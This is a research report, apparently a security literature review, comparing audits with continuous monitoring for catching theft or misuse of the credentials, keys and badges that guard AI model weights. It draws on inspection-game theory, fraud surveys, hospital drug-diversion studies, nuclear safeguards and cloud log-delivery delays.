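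*Recursive Inspection Games* (2014) builds on a game by Melvin Dresher. The inspector has fewer inspections than there are time periods, and discovers a violation only by inspecting in the period when it happens. As long as some inspections remain, both sides do best by deciding at random in each period.

In a simple version of this game, a company can make two surprise badge counts in 30 days, and an insider needs to borrow a badge on one of those days. Each day, the auditor counts with a probability equal to the number of counts left divided by the number of days left. The auditor then catches the insider with probability 2/30, whichever day the insider picks. This holds even if the insider sees every count as it happens, provided the insider must act within the 30 days. If the counts were on two fixed dates that the insider knew, the probability would be zero.

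A patient insider can still beat that rule if the company makes exactly two counts in every 30-day cycle. The insider waits for a cycle in which both counts come early, then borrows the badge at no risk until the next cycle starts. To prevent this, the auditor can make a count each day with a probability of 2/30, however recent the last count was. Some months will have no counts and others four or five, but the insider can no longer use past counts to predict when the next one will come.

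Unpredictable timing has less effect on the mean delay when evidence lasts. *Imperfect inspection games over time* extends models by Diamond in which the inspector's loss grows with the time between violation and detection. The simplest version has one check during the year and another at its end, and each check finds any violation that has already started. If the first check is always at mid-year, someone who knows this can go undetected for half a year, or about 183 days, by starting on 1 January or just after the first check. The inspector's best strategy is to choose a random time in the first 63 percent of the year, with later times in that range more likely. The expected delay is then at most 1/e of the year, about 134 days, whenever the violation starts.

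That gain disappears if the insider can see the check happen. Suppose the check comes a fraction t of the way through the year. An insider who starts on 1 January goes undetected for t of the year, and one who waits and starts just after the check goes undetected for the remaining 1 − t. These delays add up to a full year, so at least one of the two strategies gives an average delay of half a year or more, however the inspector randomises the date. An unannounced audit of accounts and permissions should therefore also be invisible to administrators, such as a program that quietly copies the account list for comparison.

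If an intruder knows the audit schedule, switching to random checks gives the company some chance of early detection, but the wait may be longer. If the intruder creates an account just after a monthly audit on a fixed date, the auditor has no chance of finding it for almost 30 days and then a 90 percent chance. If the auditor instead checks each day with probability 1/30, the chance of finding the account is 3 percent within a day, 19 percent within a week and 60 percent within 30 days.

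The company could announce how likely a check is on any day but keep the dates secret, so employees would know the risk without being able to avoid it. Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir (2002), in *Inspection games*, point out that an inspector can act as a leader in this way, by announcing a strategy and committing to it.

### Changing keys that someone may have stolen

A defender who can't detect the theft of a credential can still replace it, which is called rotation for cryptographic keys. *FlipIt* (van Dijk, Juels and colleagues, 2013) models the problem as a game between an attacker and a defender who compete for a resource such as a key or password. Either player can take control at any time at a fixed cost, but neither sees when the other does so. Players learn who had control only when they move themselves, and in some versions not even then. Each wants to control the resource for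 as much of the time as possible at the lowest cost.

Suppose the defender and attacker both act at regular intervals without knowing each other's timing. If the defender replaces the key every 30 days and the attacker steals the current key every 60 days, a theft occurs in half of the defender's intervals. The attacker holds the working key for an average of 15 days in each of those intervals, or a quarter of the time overall.

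Replacing credentials at fixed intervals works well against an attacker who can't time thefts around the replacements. Van Dijk and colleagues proved that it beats any random schedule with the same average frequency when both sides choose their intervals without feedback. This matches the audit formula, in which an intruder who arrives at a random time under a fixed 30-day interval has an average of 15 days until the next check.

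However, an attacker who can see when the key changes steals the new one immediately and controls it nearly all the time. In *Defending Against the Unknown Enemy*, Bowers, van Dijk and colleagues therefore call the common policy of resetting passwords every 90 days a poor strategy and recommend random intervals instead. An attacker notices a reset as soon as the old password fails, and usually knows the interval.

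Their figures suggest that random resets alone achieve little when passwords are cheap to steal. They assumed that control of an email account is worth $2 a day and that each reset costs the company $17. If a stolen password costs the attacker $4, the company's best random policy is a reset every 289 days on average, and the attacker still gains about $1.77 a day. If a stolen password costs $20, resets about every ten days make the attack unprofitable.

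Bowers and colleagues also worked out how often a company should rotate 10,000 authentication keys. They assumed that one attack costs $10,000 and can capture all the keys, and that each key earns the attacker $4 a year. The attacker needs three months to recover the cost, so rotating slightly more often than that removes the profit, even if the attacker knows the schedule. If the attacker doesn't know the schedule, rotating every six months is enough, because a randomly timed theft captures only half an interval on average. The company can rotate less often, every 248 days, if it has a one in 10,000 chance of detecting the theft of each key, because someone who steals them all then escapes detection only 37 percent of the time.

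This game is a poor model of weight theft, because a thief needs access only once. Van Dijk and colleagues apply it to attackers who want lasting control of a system, as opposed to "a one-time mission". The calculation of three or six months assumes that the attacker's gain builds up over time, so it doesn't apply to weight theft.

Rotation still helps if the thief waits before using a stolen key. If a thief copies a key at a random time and first uses it 20 days later, rotation every 30 days will have replaced it in two cases out of three. But Mandiant found hand-offs among criminal groups within seconds, and rotation can hardly interrupt those unless the credentials are tokens that expire almost immediately.

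Replacing a key also doesn't reveal whether anyone had stolen it. If the old key stops working and the thief gives up, the theft stays undetected, however short the rotation interval. Rotation can expose theft if the defender also logs failed attempts, because the rightful user has no reason to try a retired key, but a thief might. Bowers and colleagues mention that attackers risk detection in this way when they test whether a stolen password still works.

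Van Dijk and colleagues note that using a stolen signing key can reveal the theft, since the owner may come across a message they never signed, whereas an eavesdropper can use a stolen decryption key with little risk of detection. A thief who already has a copy of the encrypted weights could use such a key to decrypt them on a private machine, where the company has no logs to monitor or accounts to audit.

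## Have other fields compared the two methods directly?

Nobody appears to have directly compared, in published work, how soon audits and continuous monitoring catch misuse of the credentials that protect AI model weights. Other fields have used both methods for years, and fraud investigators and hospital pharmacies have recorded how long thefts went unnoticed. The thieves in those records are employees with legitimate access, so the evidence is mainly about misuse by authorized users and much less about outsiders with stolen passwords. Nuclear inspectors watch for misuse by the government that controls the material, and they have set explicit deadlines for detecting it.

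### Fraud by employees

The largest set of figures is in *Occupational Fraud 2026*, by the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE). In the summer of 2025, ACFE asked certified examiners to describe the largest case they had investigated since January 2024 in which someone defrauded their own organisation. Of the 10,276 responses, 2,402 were usable, covering 143 countries and territories. The median fraud lasted 12 months before detection, but the duration varied with how the fraud was detected.

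| How the fraud came to light | Share of cases | Median duration |
|---|---|---|
| Surveillance or monitoring | 2% | 6 months |
| Automated monitoring of transactions or data | 3% | 7 months |
| Account reconciliation | 5% | 8 months |
| Internal audit | 15% | 12 months |
| Management review | 13% | 12 months |
| Tip | 43% | 12 months |
| External audit | 2% | 18 months |
| Notification by police | 2% | 24 months |

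Automated monitoring looks much faster than internal or external audit, but there is only a one-month gap between it and the fastest periodic method, account reconciliation, which took 8 months. In account reconciliation, which is normally done periodically, staff compare two sets of records, such as the company's books and its bank statements.

The methods also catch different people. A camera above a till mostly films cashiers, while external auditors concentrate on the financial statements, where an executive may have hidden fraud for years. Financial statement fraud lasted a median of 24 months, against 9 for theft of cash on hand. Frauds by owners and executives lasted 23 months, against 8 for those by ordinary employees. These differences presumably explain some of the gap between 6 and 18 months.

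ACFE also compared organisations that had a particular control when the fraud took place with organisations that lacked it.

| Control | Median duration with it | Median duration without it |
|---|---|---|
| Surprise audits | 8 months | 16 months |
| Proactive data monitoring and analysis | 9 months | 16 months |
| Management review | 10 months | 18 months |
| Job rotation or mandatory holidays | 8 months | 12 months |
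| Internal audit department | 12 months | 18 months |
| Code of conduct | 12 months | 18 months |
| External audit of financial statements | 12 months | 15 months |

This is the closest the fraud data comes to a direct comparison, and surprise audits do slightly better than data monitoring. That fits the theory of inspection games, in which checks work better when nobody can predict them. But a one-month difference is too small to rank the two controls, and many organisations probably had both.

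It is also doubtful that either control caused all of the difference in fraud duration associated with it. Organisations with a code of conduct found fraud six months sooner, even though a code can't detect anything itself. It may encourage staff to report what they see. Organisations with at least 100 employees were more than three times as likely as smaller ones to have data monitoring, and likewise surprise audits, so the comparison is partly between large organisations and small ones. But fraud lasted just as long in organisations with employee support programmes as in those without, so good management in general doesn't seem to explain everything.

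Automatic alerts probably account for only a small part of the seven-month difference. Automated monitoring found 3 percent of all the frauds, and 49 percent of the organisations had proactive data monitoring. Even if every automatic detection happened at those organisations, such detections made up only about 6 percent of their cases. If monitoring had caught those cases on the first day, and the other 94 percent had lasted as long as frauds at organisations without monitoring, the median would have fallen from 16 months to about 14, not to 9, given the spread of durations in the survey. The rest of the difference might come from frauds that auditors and managers found using the data analysis, but that the examiners recorded as found by audit or review. It might also come from deterrence, or from other differences between the organisations.

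Like the breach statistics, the survey covers only cases that somebody detected. The examiners also picked their largest case, and had to be reasonably sure who the culprit was. If a monitoring system catches an employee in the first week, after a loss of $200, an examiner with a bigger case will leave that one out, so the survey will understate what monitoring achieves. On its page about the survey, ACFE says only that controls are "associated with" quicker detection, but the report suggests that active methods can uncover fraud up to four times faster than passive ones. That ratio compares the 6-month median for surveillance with the 24-month median for cases that the police brought to the victim, which may have been harder to find by any method.

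In 43 percent of cases, the organisation first learned of the fraud from a tip rather than from an audit or a monitoring system. More than half of these tips came from employees. A company that compares only its audits with its logs would leave out tips, the most common way fraud is discovered.

### Drugs stolen from hospital cabinets

Hospitals can make a closer comparison, because they can run new software on old records and see when it would have raised an alert. Nurses take controlled drugs such as opioids from automated dispensing cabinets, which log who took what. Nurses also record how much they gave the patient and how much they discarded. If a nurse takes 10 milligrams and the records show 6 given and none discarded or returned, 4 milligrams are unaccounted for.

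Knight, May and colleagues (2022), in *Detecting drug diversion in health-system data using machine learning and advanced analytics*, collected such records from ten American hospitals in four health systems. The hospitals had been looking for theft by using the cabinets' daily reports of discrepancies and monthly reports of unusual use, and by asking staff to report colleagues who seemed impaired. The new software combined the cabinet logs with patients' records and, where a hospital could supply them, inventories, wholesalers' records and employees' time clocks. It classified each movement of a drug as high or low risk for theft.

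The researchers gave the software 8 to 24 months of old data, covering 27.9 million transactions by about 20,800 clinicians. The clinicians included 22 nurses whom the hospitals already knew to have stolen drugs, though the people running the test didn't know which ones. In all 22 cases, the software flagged a transaction before the hospital had begun to investigate. The median lead was 74 days and the mean was 160, with a range from 7 to 579. One health system accounts for most of the difference between the median and the mean. Its nine cases averaged 288 days, while the other thirteen averaged 71.

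These gains are large, but they are measured from the software's first alert to the day the hospital acted on a suspicion. To train the model, Knight and colleagues labelled the riskiest 2 percent of transactions as high-risk. If the model also flagged 2 percent of the historical data, it produced about 560,000 alerts, or 27 per clinician. Most innocent nurses would then have had alerts too, and an investigator would have needed a reason to single out a thief's first alert.

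The dates of the first alerts raise the same doubt. For six of the 22 nurses, the first alert came at the start of the available data, in one case 36 minutes into the first day. Knight and colleagues suggest that older data might have shown even earlier detection, which is possible if the thefts were already under way. But software that flags nearly everyone within a few weeks would produce the same pattern. The study doesn't compare these dates with the first alerts of a random sample of other nurses, which would help distinguish the two explanations.

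The reported accuracy of 96.3 percent does not help much either. It measures how well the model reproduced the researchers' own labels on a smaller sample, in which "high-risk" meant the top 2 percent rather than a confirmed theft. Knight and colleagues acknowledge that they tested whether the software catches known thieves, but not how often it flags innocent people.

The study also changed several things at once. The software had more sources of data than the monthly reports and a better way to analyse them, and it would have examined them every day. If the hospitals had run it only once every 30 days, alerts would have come about 15 days later on average, and at most 30 days later. In 17 of the 22 cases, the software's lead over the existing methods was longer than 30 days, so a monthly run would still have been faster. The study is therefore better evidence for combining records and analysing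 them well than for examining them continuously.

Two of the six authors, including Knight, worked for Invistics, the company that developed and sold the software. The US National Institute on Drug Abuse supported the research. According to Politico's *Drugs stolen from hospitals remains a stubborn problem*, the institute gave Invistics more than $2.1 million in grants from 2017 to 2019. The grant record, as reproduced by Grantome, describes a further test that would use near-real-time data and check whether the software raises fewer false alarms than current methods. Such a test would be much more useful to a security team than the replay.

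The software may also shorten the time it takes to recognize an alert as theft. Its users said checking one clinician's records took 10 to 30 minutes, compared with 4 to 20 hours by hand. Shaw reports in *Anesthesiology News* that hospitals closed each theft investigation about 40 days sooner in 2024 than in 2023, but this measures the length of investigations, not how long the thieves had gone unnoticed.

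Hospitals often keep continuous records but do not review them continuously. In *Insights from a National Survey on Controlled Substance Diversion Practices*, a survey of US hospital pharmacies, all the responding health systems had cameras in the critical areas where staff handle controlled drugs, but only 47 percent said that anyone monitors them. Health systems that compared invoices with purchase orders most commonly did so once a month.

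### Measured inventories and seals on nuclear material

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) verifies that governments don't divert nuclear material from civil use to weapons. According to the trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International, the agency's basic method is material accountancy, with containment and surveillance as important complements.

Accountancy is a periodic audit. The operator of a plant takes the amount at the last inventory, adds what has arrived since, subtracts what has left, and compares the result with a new measurement. Inspectors make independent measurements to check the operator's figures. The difference is the material unaccounted for:

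(opening inventory + receipts − shipments) − closing inventory

Suppose a plant starts the year with 100 kilograms of plutonium, receives 50 and ships 45. It should then hold 105 kilograms. If the inspectors find 104, one kilogram is unaccounted for. But each of these four measurements has some error, and if the combined error is often as large as a kilogram, the shortfall is only weak evidence of theft.

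Containment and surveillance rely on seals, which show whether someone has opened a container since the last visit, and cameras, which record movements in a storage hall. Neither can measure how much plutonium a container holds, but as long as the seal is intact, inspectors have good reason to believe that the contents still match their earlier measurement. If someone breaks the seal or the camera fails, only a new measurement can establish what is left. Inspectors use seals and cameras alongside accountancy because accountancy can show that material has gone but not on which day it left, and the inventory may come months afterwards.

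The IAEA has a separate goal for each problem. FDD (2017), an American research institute, explains that the quantity goal concerns whether anyone diverted a significant quantity between inventories, which are usually a year apart. A significant quantity is roughly the amount needed for one bomb. The timeliness goal requires inspections in between, so that the agency can also rule out an abrupt diversion. The IAEA put more emphasis on the quantity goal in its overall evaluation.

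For timeliness, training slides from the IAEA give three goals, which also determine how often inspectors visit:

- One month for unirradiated direct-use material, such as separated plutonium, which is ready to be made into a weapon.
- Three months for irradiated direct-use material, such as the plutonium inside spent fuel, which a government would first have to extract.
- Twelve months for indirect-use material, such as low-enriched uranium, which needs further enrichment.

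These goals roughly follow the time a government would need to turn the material into parts for a bomb. The estimate is deliberately pessimistic. According to the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, it assumes that the government already has all the secret facilities it needs, has tested the process, and has built and tested the bomb's other components. The IAEA may accept a longer detection time in a country where it has concluded there is no undeclared nuclear material or activity.

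The goals don't show, though, that inspectors would catch a diversion within a month. Too few diversions are publicly known to measure how long either method takes to detect one, so the nuclear case offers a reasoned design but no comparison of results.

### Copied files don't go missing

The IAEA's way of choosing a deadline is probably the most useful idea for AI developers to borrow. A developer could estimate how long a thief with everything else ready would need to copy the weights and put them to use, then set the frequency of checks accordingly. The interval between checks would be far shorter than a month, because someone who has copied the weights only needs suitable computers to run them. A government that diverts plutonium still has to make a weapon, and other countries may be able to stop it in the meantime.

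Some of the hospital software's comparisons would also work for credentials, because they don't depend on a shortage. Knight and colleagues checked whether clinicians' accounts had been active while their owners weren't clocked in. A developer could similarly compare logins and badge swipes with working hours, and each large read of the weights with a list of approved jobs. These checks could expose an outsider who uses a copied password at night. They would be less effective against an engineer who steals during an ordinary working day, and the working-hours check would be useless for a backup program that runs at all hours.

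Much of the evidence for audits doesn't apply to model weights, because it comes from audits that look for missing money, drugs or uranium. Account reconciliation can find fraud because the bank balance is too low, and a pharmacist can find theft because a vial is gone. If a thief copies two terabytes of weights, the company still has the originals, so an inventory would find nothing missing, however precise it was.

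Audits work better for physical keys, badges and hardware keys than for digital access. An auditor can count these objects exactly, which makes them even easier to audit than plutonium, where an apparent loss may be a measurement error. For digital access, the auditor has to look for unapproved accounts and stray copies, and an intruder who sends the weights straight out of the network may leave neither behind. A developer could still draw up a balance for its network traffic by comparing the amount of data that left with the amount it meant to send, but only if it measures every exit.

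Fraud and drug theft also tend to continue for months, which gives the defender many chances to notice them and limit the loss. In the ACFE survey, the median loss was $40,000 for frauds detected within six months and $1,115,000 for those that lasted more than five years. The benefit of earlier detection largely disappears when a thief copies the weights only once. The fraud figures are a better guide to an insider who copies each new model as the company trains it, because catching that person eight months sooner could protect later models.

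## Which method finds missing or misused physical keys and badges sooner?

A company usually discovers that a metal key is missing the next time somebody counts the keys, unless the person who lost it reports it first. An electronic key cabinet can cut this delay to a few hours for keys that must be returned every day. A badge reader is better at recording misuse than at revealing a loss, because a lost badge produces no log entries until someone tries it at a door. There is little measured evidence for any of this. The best-documented case comes from an American nuclear weapons laboratory, where senior managers learned of a missing set of master keys 18 days after security staff did.

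### How a key inventory works

Elkins and Farrar (2000), in *User's Guide on Controlling Locks, Keys and Access Cards*, set out the practice that the US Navy recommends to military bases. An inventory under their scheme works roughly as follows:

1. One log matches each key's code with the lock it opens and the lock's location.
2. Other records show who has each key. Someone who keeps a key signs for it. Someone who borrows one signs a daily log, which gives the time, the key's serial number, the person who handed it over and, later, its return.
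3. A custodian counts the keys and compares the result with the records.
4. If a key is missing, a locksmith changes the locks it opens.

Suppose the records list 200 keys. The custodian finds 140 on their hooks and signatures for another 58, so two are unaccounted for. The custodian also has to ask the 58 holders to show their keys, because a lost key stays signed out in the log and a check of the paperwork alone would miss it.

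Changing the locks can be expensive. In a master-keyed building, each lock has its own key and a master key opens them all. Elkins and Farrar warn that losing a top-level master key may mean re-keying the entire site. They advise against master keys for any lock that protects classified or high-value assets, which presumably includes the lock on a server room that holds model weights.

The guide sets different intervals for different keys. The last column of the table gives the average wait for the next count, which is half the interval.

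| Keys | Interval between counts | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| Controlled keys at a large base's key centre | One shift | 4 hours, for eight-hour shifts |
| Keys to chemical and special weapons | One month, with an extra count at each change of custody | 15 days or less |
| Keys that a subdivision of the base looks after | One month | 15 days |
| All keys in a custodian's accounts | Three months | About 6 weeks |
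| Keys to arms, ammunition and explosives | Six months | 3 months |
| All issued keys, in a sample plan for general use | One year | 6 months |

Keys to an ammunition store must never leave the facility or stay with one person overnight, and staff log each time someone takes one, so a missing key should come to light the same day. The count every six months is a backstop in case that routine fails. But bases may destroy completed key logs after 90 days, so by the time a count reveals a missing key, the record of who last took it may be gone.

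### What the formal rules require

NIST's controls let each organisation choose how often to count its keys (PE-3) and review its physical access logs (PE-6). FedRAMP's *Physical and Environmental Protection (PE)*, from the US government's programme for approving cloud services, reproduces both controls without adding an interval.

The General Services Administration's *IT Security Procedural Guide* (2025) requires an inventory of physical access devices every year, new keys and combinations at least once a year, and a review of the access logs at least once a year and after any physical security incident. Penn State's *Audits & Best Practices* describes a similar schedule, with a compulsory audit of keys, generally in the autumn, and one of card access in the spring. Departments may do further checks each semester and must report a lost key immediately.

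If staff review a badge log only once a year, the first entry made with a stolen badge will go unread for six months on average, unless an incident prompts an earlier look. The annual reviewers may not be looking for misuse, since the General Services Administration says the review is meant to ensure that staff are keeping the logs and that the entries contain the required information. The agency also requires intrusion alarms and surveillance equipment for its more sensitive systems. These can catch someone who breaks in but are less likely to catch someone with a working badge. The agency's guide explicitly calls for only temperature and humidity readings to be monitored "continuously".

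### Cabinets and badge readers

An electronic key cabinet automates both the signature and the count. The user enters a code or presents a card, and the cabinet releases the key and records the user and the time. Some of the models that Elkins and Farrar list also sound an alarm if an unauthorised person takes a key or a key isn't returned by its deadline.

Suppose an engineer takes the server-room key at 9 a.m. and has to return it by 6 p.m. If someone steals it from her desk at 10, the key cabinet's overdue alarm sounds eight hours later. A monthly count would take far longer to reveal the theft, but a guard who counts the keys every shift would find it at least as soon. The cabinet's main advantage over the guard is that it still works on days when the guard is busy. An overdue alarm needs a deadline, so it doesn't help with a key that an employee keeps for a year.

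When someone presents a badge to a door's reader, a controller checks whether that badge is allowed to open that door at that hour, and the system records the badge, the door and the time. If the readers share a central database, security staff can cancel a lost badge by deleting it there. Anyone who then tries the badge will be refused, and if the system records refusals, staff can learn within seconds that someone tried it.

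A mechanical lock doesn't record that a stolen key was used. A key cabinet can record who took the key and when, but not which doors they opened.

If someone copies a key and returns the original on time, neither a count nor an overdue alarm will reveal the copy. Elkins and Farrar recommend changing high-security locks at least once a year, partly to defeat illegal duplicates. With yearly changes, a copy made at a random time would work for six months on average. For supply areas with a lot of pilfering, they suggest considering a change at least three times a year, which would cut the average to two months. Changing a lock, like changing a digital key, stops further misuse but doesn't reveal whether any has already happened.

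Seals can help reveal that a key may have been copied, at least for keys that people seldom need. Under the Navy's sample plan, a duty officer signs for a sealed container of keys and passes it on unopened. An intact seal suggests that nobody has taken the keys out. If the seal is broken, somebody counts the contents and tells the security officer at once. Even if every key is there, whoever opened the container may have copied one and put it back. An AI developer could protect its break-glass keys in the same way.

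A lent badge produces a valid log entry under its owner's name, a weakness badge logs share with login records. According to US prosecutors in the Google trade-secret case, a colleague scanned an engineer's badge to make it look as if the engineer was at work when he was in China. Requiring a PIN doesn't prevent this, because the owner can share the PIN too. A fingerprint or hand scan is much harder to share.

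A person can also follow a badge-holder through the door, called tailgating, which leaves one log entry for two people. Elkins and Farrar recommend full-height turnstiles or mantraps (small lobbies with a door at each end) for the highest level of protection. Without them, a company could compare badge records with computer logins. If an engineer's account logs in at a terminal inside the server room but her badge never opened the door, either she followed someone in or somebody else is using her account.

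### Nine keys and three cards at Livermore

Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, which does research on nuclear weapons, used both metal keys and Tesa cards (plastic cards for electronic locks) in 2003. The Department of Energy Office of Inspector General's *Reporting of Security Incidents at the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory* (2003) describes how the laboratory lost master versions of both.

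Staff discovered on 12 April that a master card was missing, and on 17 April that a set of six master keys was missing. Between them, the card and keys opened locks leading to some of the most sensitive areas of the site. The guard force searched for the keys for several days, then moved on to other work without finding them. One of its officials told the inspectors that keys had gone missing before and had always turned up.

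They also tried to get a duplicate set made. On 5 May, an employee in the lock shop learned of this and alerted the security department, and senior managers and the Department of Energy were told of the loss the same day. The department's rules had given the laboratory 24 hours to decide whether to report the incident. Livermore's security office then classed it as causing no damage to national security, until a senior federal official intervened on 9 May.

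News of the missing card travelled even more slowly. The officer who lost it told his supervisor in April, but top managers didn't find out for about six weeks, according to the Los Angeles Times' *3 Officials at Livermore Lab Suspended* (2003). The laboratory put three security managers on leave for two weeks. Security officials knew about the card by 14 May, when they first discussed the implications of losing both kinds of master at once. The guard force's report of the loss was dated 12 April, but the office that reports incidents to the department didn't receive it until about 30 May, after an employee in another part of the laboratory alerted senior management.

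In May, Livermore also began a complete inventory of its master keys and cards and found another three keys and two cards missing.

| Missing items | When staff first noticed | When Livermore told the department | Delay in reporting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 master card | 12 April | 30 May | 48 days |
| 6 master keys | 17 April | 5 May | 18 days |
| 2 master keys | More than three years earlier | 30 May | More than three years |
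| 1 master key | During the May inventory | 31 May | Weeks at most |
| 2 master cards | During the May inventory | 2 June | Weeks at most |

The fire department had told the guard force about the two keys in the third row more than three years before. The guards did nothing because they assumed the fire department's set had fewer keys than other sets.

All of these delays run from the moment someone noticed the loss. The inspectors' report doesn't establish when any of the twelve items went missing, so the full detection delay is unknown even in this case. But staff had noticed nine of the twelve losses before the inventory began, and the inventory revealed the other three. Two of those three were cards that the guard force had put into storage. People tend to notice when a key they use goes missing, but a stored one can be missing for years if nobody counts it.

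In the first two cases, the longest documented delays came after someone had noticed the loss. An hourly count would have helped little if the guards had responded to its result as they did to the missing keys. Senior managers learned of both losses because an employee spoke up. Similarly, tips uncovered more frauds than any other method in the ACFE survey.

Surveys and self-assessments at Livermore since 2000 had also consistently rated the areas that included key control as "satisfactory". A 2003 survey confirmed that the lock and key records existed but didn't test whether they were accurate.

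Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory first estimated that replacing or upgrading about 100,000 locks in 526 buildings would cost $1.7 million. The federal agency that oversees the laboratory disputed the estimate but did not give the inspectors another one. In November, the laboratory's *Statement on OIG Report on Locks and Keys* (2003) put the replacement cost at $333,000 for 1,300 locks. That is $256 per lock, compared with $17 in the first estimate, so the two figures almost certainly cover different work.

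It is also unclear how much of the bill the missing keys caused. The inspectors heard that Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory had planned no such project before the loss, but the laboratory said the loss had only accelerated a modernisation programme already under way. It also said there was no evidence of any harm to classified materials. That is only mildly reassuring for the metal keys, because a mechanical lock wouldn't have recorded their use.

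### Badge permissions that nobody removed

Inspectors returned to Livermore after an employee lost a Tesa card in 2014. They wanted to know whether the laboratory's records of who could open which doors were correct. According to the Department of Energy Office of Inspector General's *Alleged Tesa Access Issues at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory* (2017), the employee's record listed 63 locks:

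- For 44 of them, the laboratory couldn't show that the employee had any current need for access.
- Five were in a part of the laboratory where the employee had never needed to go. An official thought that staff might have confused the employee with a colleague who had a similar name.
- One lock was no longer in service. Staff had removed it from its door in 2011, but it remained on the records of more than 500 people until 2015.
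- The other 13 were on lockboxes for a classified computer network, which the employee did have a reason to use.

The mistaken access to the five locks lasted about three years and was discovered by accident. At Livermore, the owner of a lost card had to deactivate it by inserting the replacement into every lock on the list. This employee didn't do so at those five doors, so staff removed the access. No review had found the error. One part of the laboratory had skipped the annual reviews that its own security plan required, and another's annual review had missed access that the employee no longer needed.

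A badge log probably wouldn't have exposed this mistake either, because the employee didn't know about the extra access and so presumably never used it. Finding the mistake required someone to compare the employee's permissions with their job. Unneeded permissions matter when a card goes missing, because whoever finds the card may be able to open those doors too.

The inspectors also examined the records of 85 other employees whose circumstances should have led to a change in the database.

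| Reason for a change | Employees checked | Late or missing changes | Length of delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lost card | 29 | 8 | 14 working days on average, after adjusting for one case of 830 |
| Change in security clearance | 23 | 8 | 6 to 40 days, where staff made the change at all |
| Order denying access | 33 | 7 | 112 days on average, after adjusting for one case of 1,009 |

These delays measure how long the laboratory took to act on events it already knew about, so they don't show how long a lost card went unnoticed. The inspectors also chose these employees from high-risk groups, which makes the proportions a poor guide to the laboratory as a whole.

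They thought the delay in disabling the lost card that prompted the inspection might have created a minimal risk, confined to low-level administrative areas. More sensitive areas also required a PIN. People under an order denying access normally weren't allowed on the site at all.

Much of the delay with lost cards came from the design of the locks. An owner who had to visit dozens of doors to cancel a card could easily take more than the three working days the laboratory allowed. If the readers had shared a central database, staff could have cancelled the card as soon as they heard it was missing.

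### Choosing a method for each device

The Livermore case supports counting metal keys regularly, but it doesn't show how often to count them or whether electronic cabinets work better, because neither inspection compared these options. A server room that holds weights might have only a dozen keys. Counting them takes a few minutes, so an AI developer can do it every shift, and it would be hard to justify doing it only once a year. Electronic cabinets become more useful as the number of keys grows.

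The case for monitoring badges continuously is based mostly on how badge readers work, since neither inspection measured how quickly a reader triggered an alert. An automatic rule could flag a cancelled badge within seconds of its use, or flag a badge that enters two distant buildings within five minutes. An annual audit would almost certainly take longer to find such use, if it found it at all. The 2017 inspection is better evidence for also reviewing permissions and checking that someone does the reviews.

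Hardware security keys combine features of both. An employee who needs one to log in will usually notice its loss by the next working day, well before a monthly count. Spares kept in a drawer are more like Livermore's stored cards and need counting. If a thief uses a stolen hardware key, the evidence will be in the login records, where stolen passwords and tokens also leave traces.

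## How quickly do logs reveal misuse of digital credentials?

On the big cloud services, an automatic rule can flag a stolen password or key about ten minutes after someone uses it. That assumes the service records the event, the record arrives on time and somebody has written a rule for it. Often the service doesn't record when someone reads model weights, because Amazon's and Google's clouds log reads of stored files only if the customer turns that logging on.

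### From the request to the alert

Suppose an intruder uses an engineer's stolen access key to download weights from cloud storage. The company recognises the theft after four steps:

1. The storage service records the request.
2. The service delivers the record to wherever the company analyses its logs.
3. A rule or statistical model examines the record and raises an alert.
4. An analyst opens the alert and realises that the engineer did not make the request.

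The providers publish delays for the second and third steps. The ones in the table come from *Getting and viewing your CloudTrail log files* by AWS, Amazon's cloud business; *Understand rule detection delays* and *When to expect findings in Security Command Center* by Google Cloud; and Microsoft's documentation for Entra, its sign-in service.

| Step | Service | Usual delay | Slower cases |
|---|---|---|---|
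| Event to delivered log | AWS CloudTrail | About 5 minutes on average | No guaranteed maximum |
| Unusual activity to delivered notice | AWS CloudTrail Insights | Within 30 minutes | Up to 36 hours for the first notice after a customer enables the service |
| Written log to finding | Google Security Command Center | Generally under 15 minutes | Not stated |
| Rule about a single event | Google Security Operations | Under 5 minutes | Longer if the rule consults a list |
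| Rule about several events | Google Security Operations | About 20 minutes | 5 to 8 hours if data arrive late |
| Suspicious sign-in to report | Microsoft Entra | 5 to 10 minutes | Up to 48 hours for checks done after the sign-in |

A company that sends its AWS logs to Google's rule engine would therefore wait about ten minutes for an alert about a single event.

Measured delivery times support the AWS figure. Cox (2023), in *How fast is CloudTrail today?*, measured a week of deliveries in the accounts of Tracebit, a company that sells decoy credentials. The average delay was about two and a half minutes, and 99 percent of records arrived within slightly more than five minutes. Fewer than one in 3,000 took longer than ten minutes, but the slowest took over 16 hours, and Cox found nothing about the slow events that explained the delays.

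Cox infers that CloudTrail starts a five-minute timer at the first event, collects whatever follows, and writes a file when the time is up. In a region (a group of data centres) where the company did little, nearly every record took the full five minutes to arrive, compared with an average of 2 minutes 44 seconds in its busiest region. He says an intruder wanting to stay undetected for longer would choose a quiet region, though on these figures they would gain only about two minutes.

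Rules add more delay when they combine evidence. Google runs its simplest rules on each record as it arrives, but runs rules that compare several events on a schedule: every ten minutes, every hour or every day. A rule that counts events over a period can't finish until the period is over. A rule that looks for a missing record waits at least an hour, in case the record is late. This wait affects some of the most useful checks for weights, such as those for a large read that matches no approved job, or a login at a server-room terminal without a badge entry.

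Rules that depend on background information about people and machines are even slower. Google's system can take 30 hours, and in some cases eight days, to generate some of that information. A company protecting model weights should probably run both crude rules that work in minutes and more discriminating ones that may take hours.

A company can set Microsoft's real-time checks to demand a second factor or block the login when a sign-in looks suspicious, before any analyst is involved. The five to ten minutes in the table is only the delay before the details appear in a report. Microsoft's later checks use more evidence, but an intruder may have had two days of access by the time those checks finish.

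No provider can say how long the fourth step takes, because it depends on the customer's staff.

### Where the chain breaks

Google always logs administrative actions, such as changing who can open a storage area. It does not log the listing or downloading of files unless the customer enables "Data Access" logs, according to Google Cloud's *Cloud Audit Logs with Cloud Storage*. AWS has a similar default. AWS's *WKLD.07* advises customers to turn on logging of reads and writes, for an extra charge, for any storage that holds sensitive data. With the default settings on either service, an intruder with a stolen key could download all the weights without the audit logs recording any of the downloads.

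If a company keeps its encryption keys in AWS's key management service, an intruder who needs a key to read the weights leaves a record even when the storage log is off. CloudTrail logs each request to the service, including requests to decrypt, and AWS keeps 90 days of this history by default. The record shows that someone requested decryption, but it is a poor guide to how much data they then copied.

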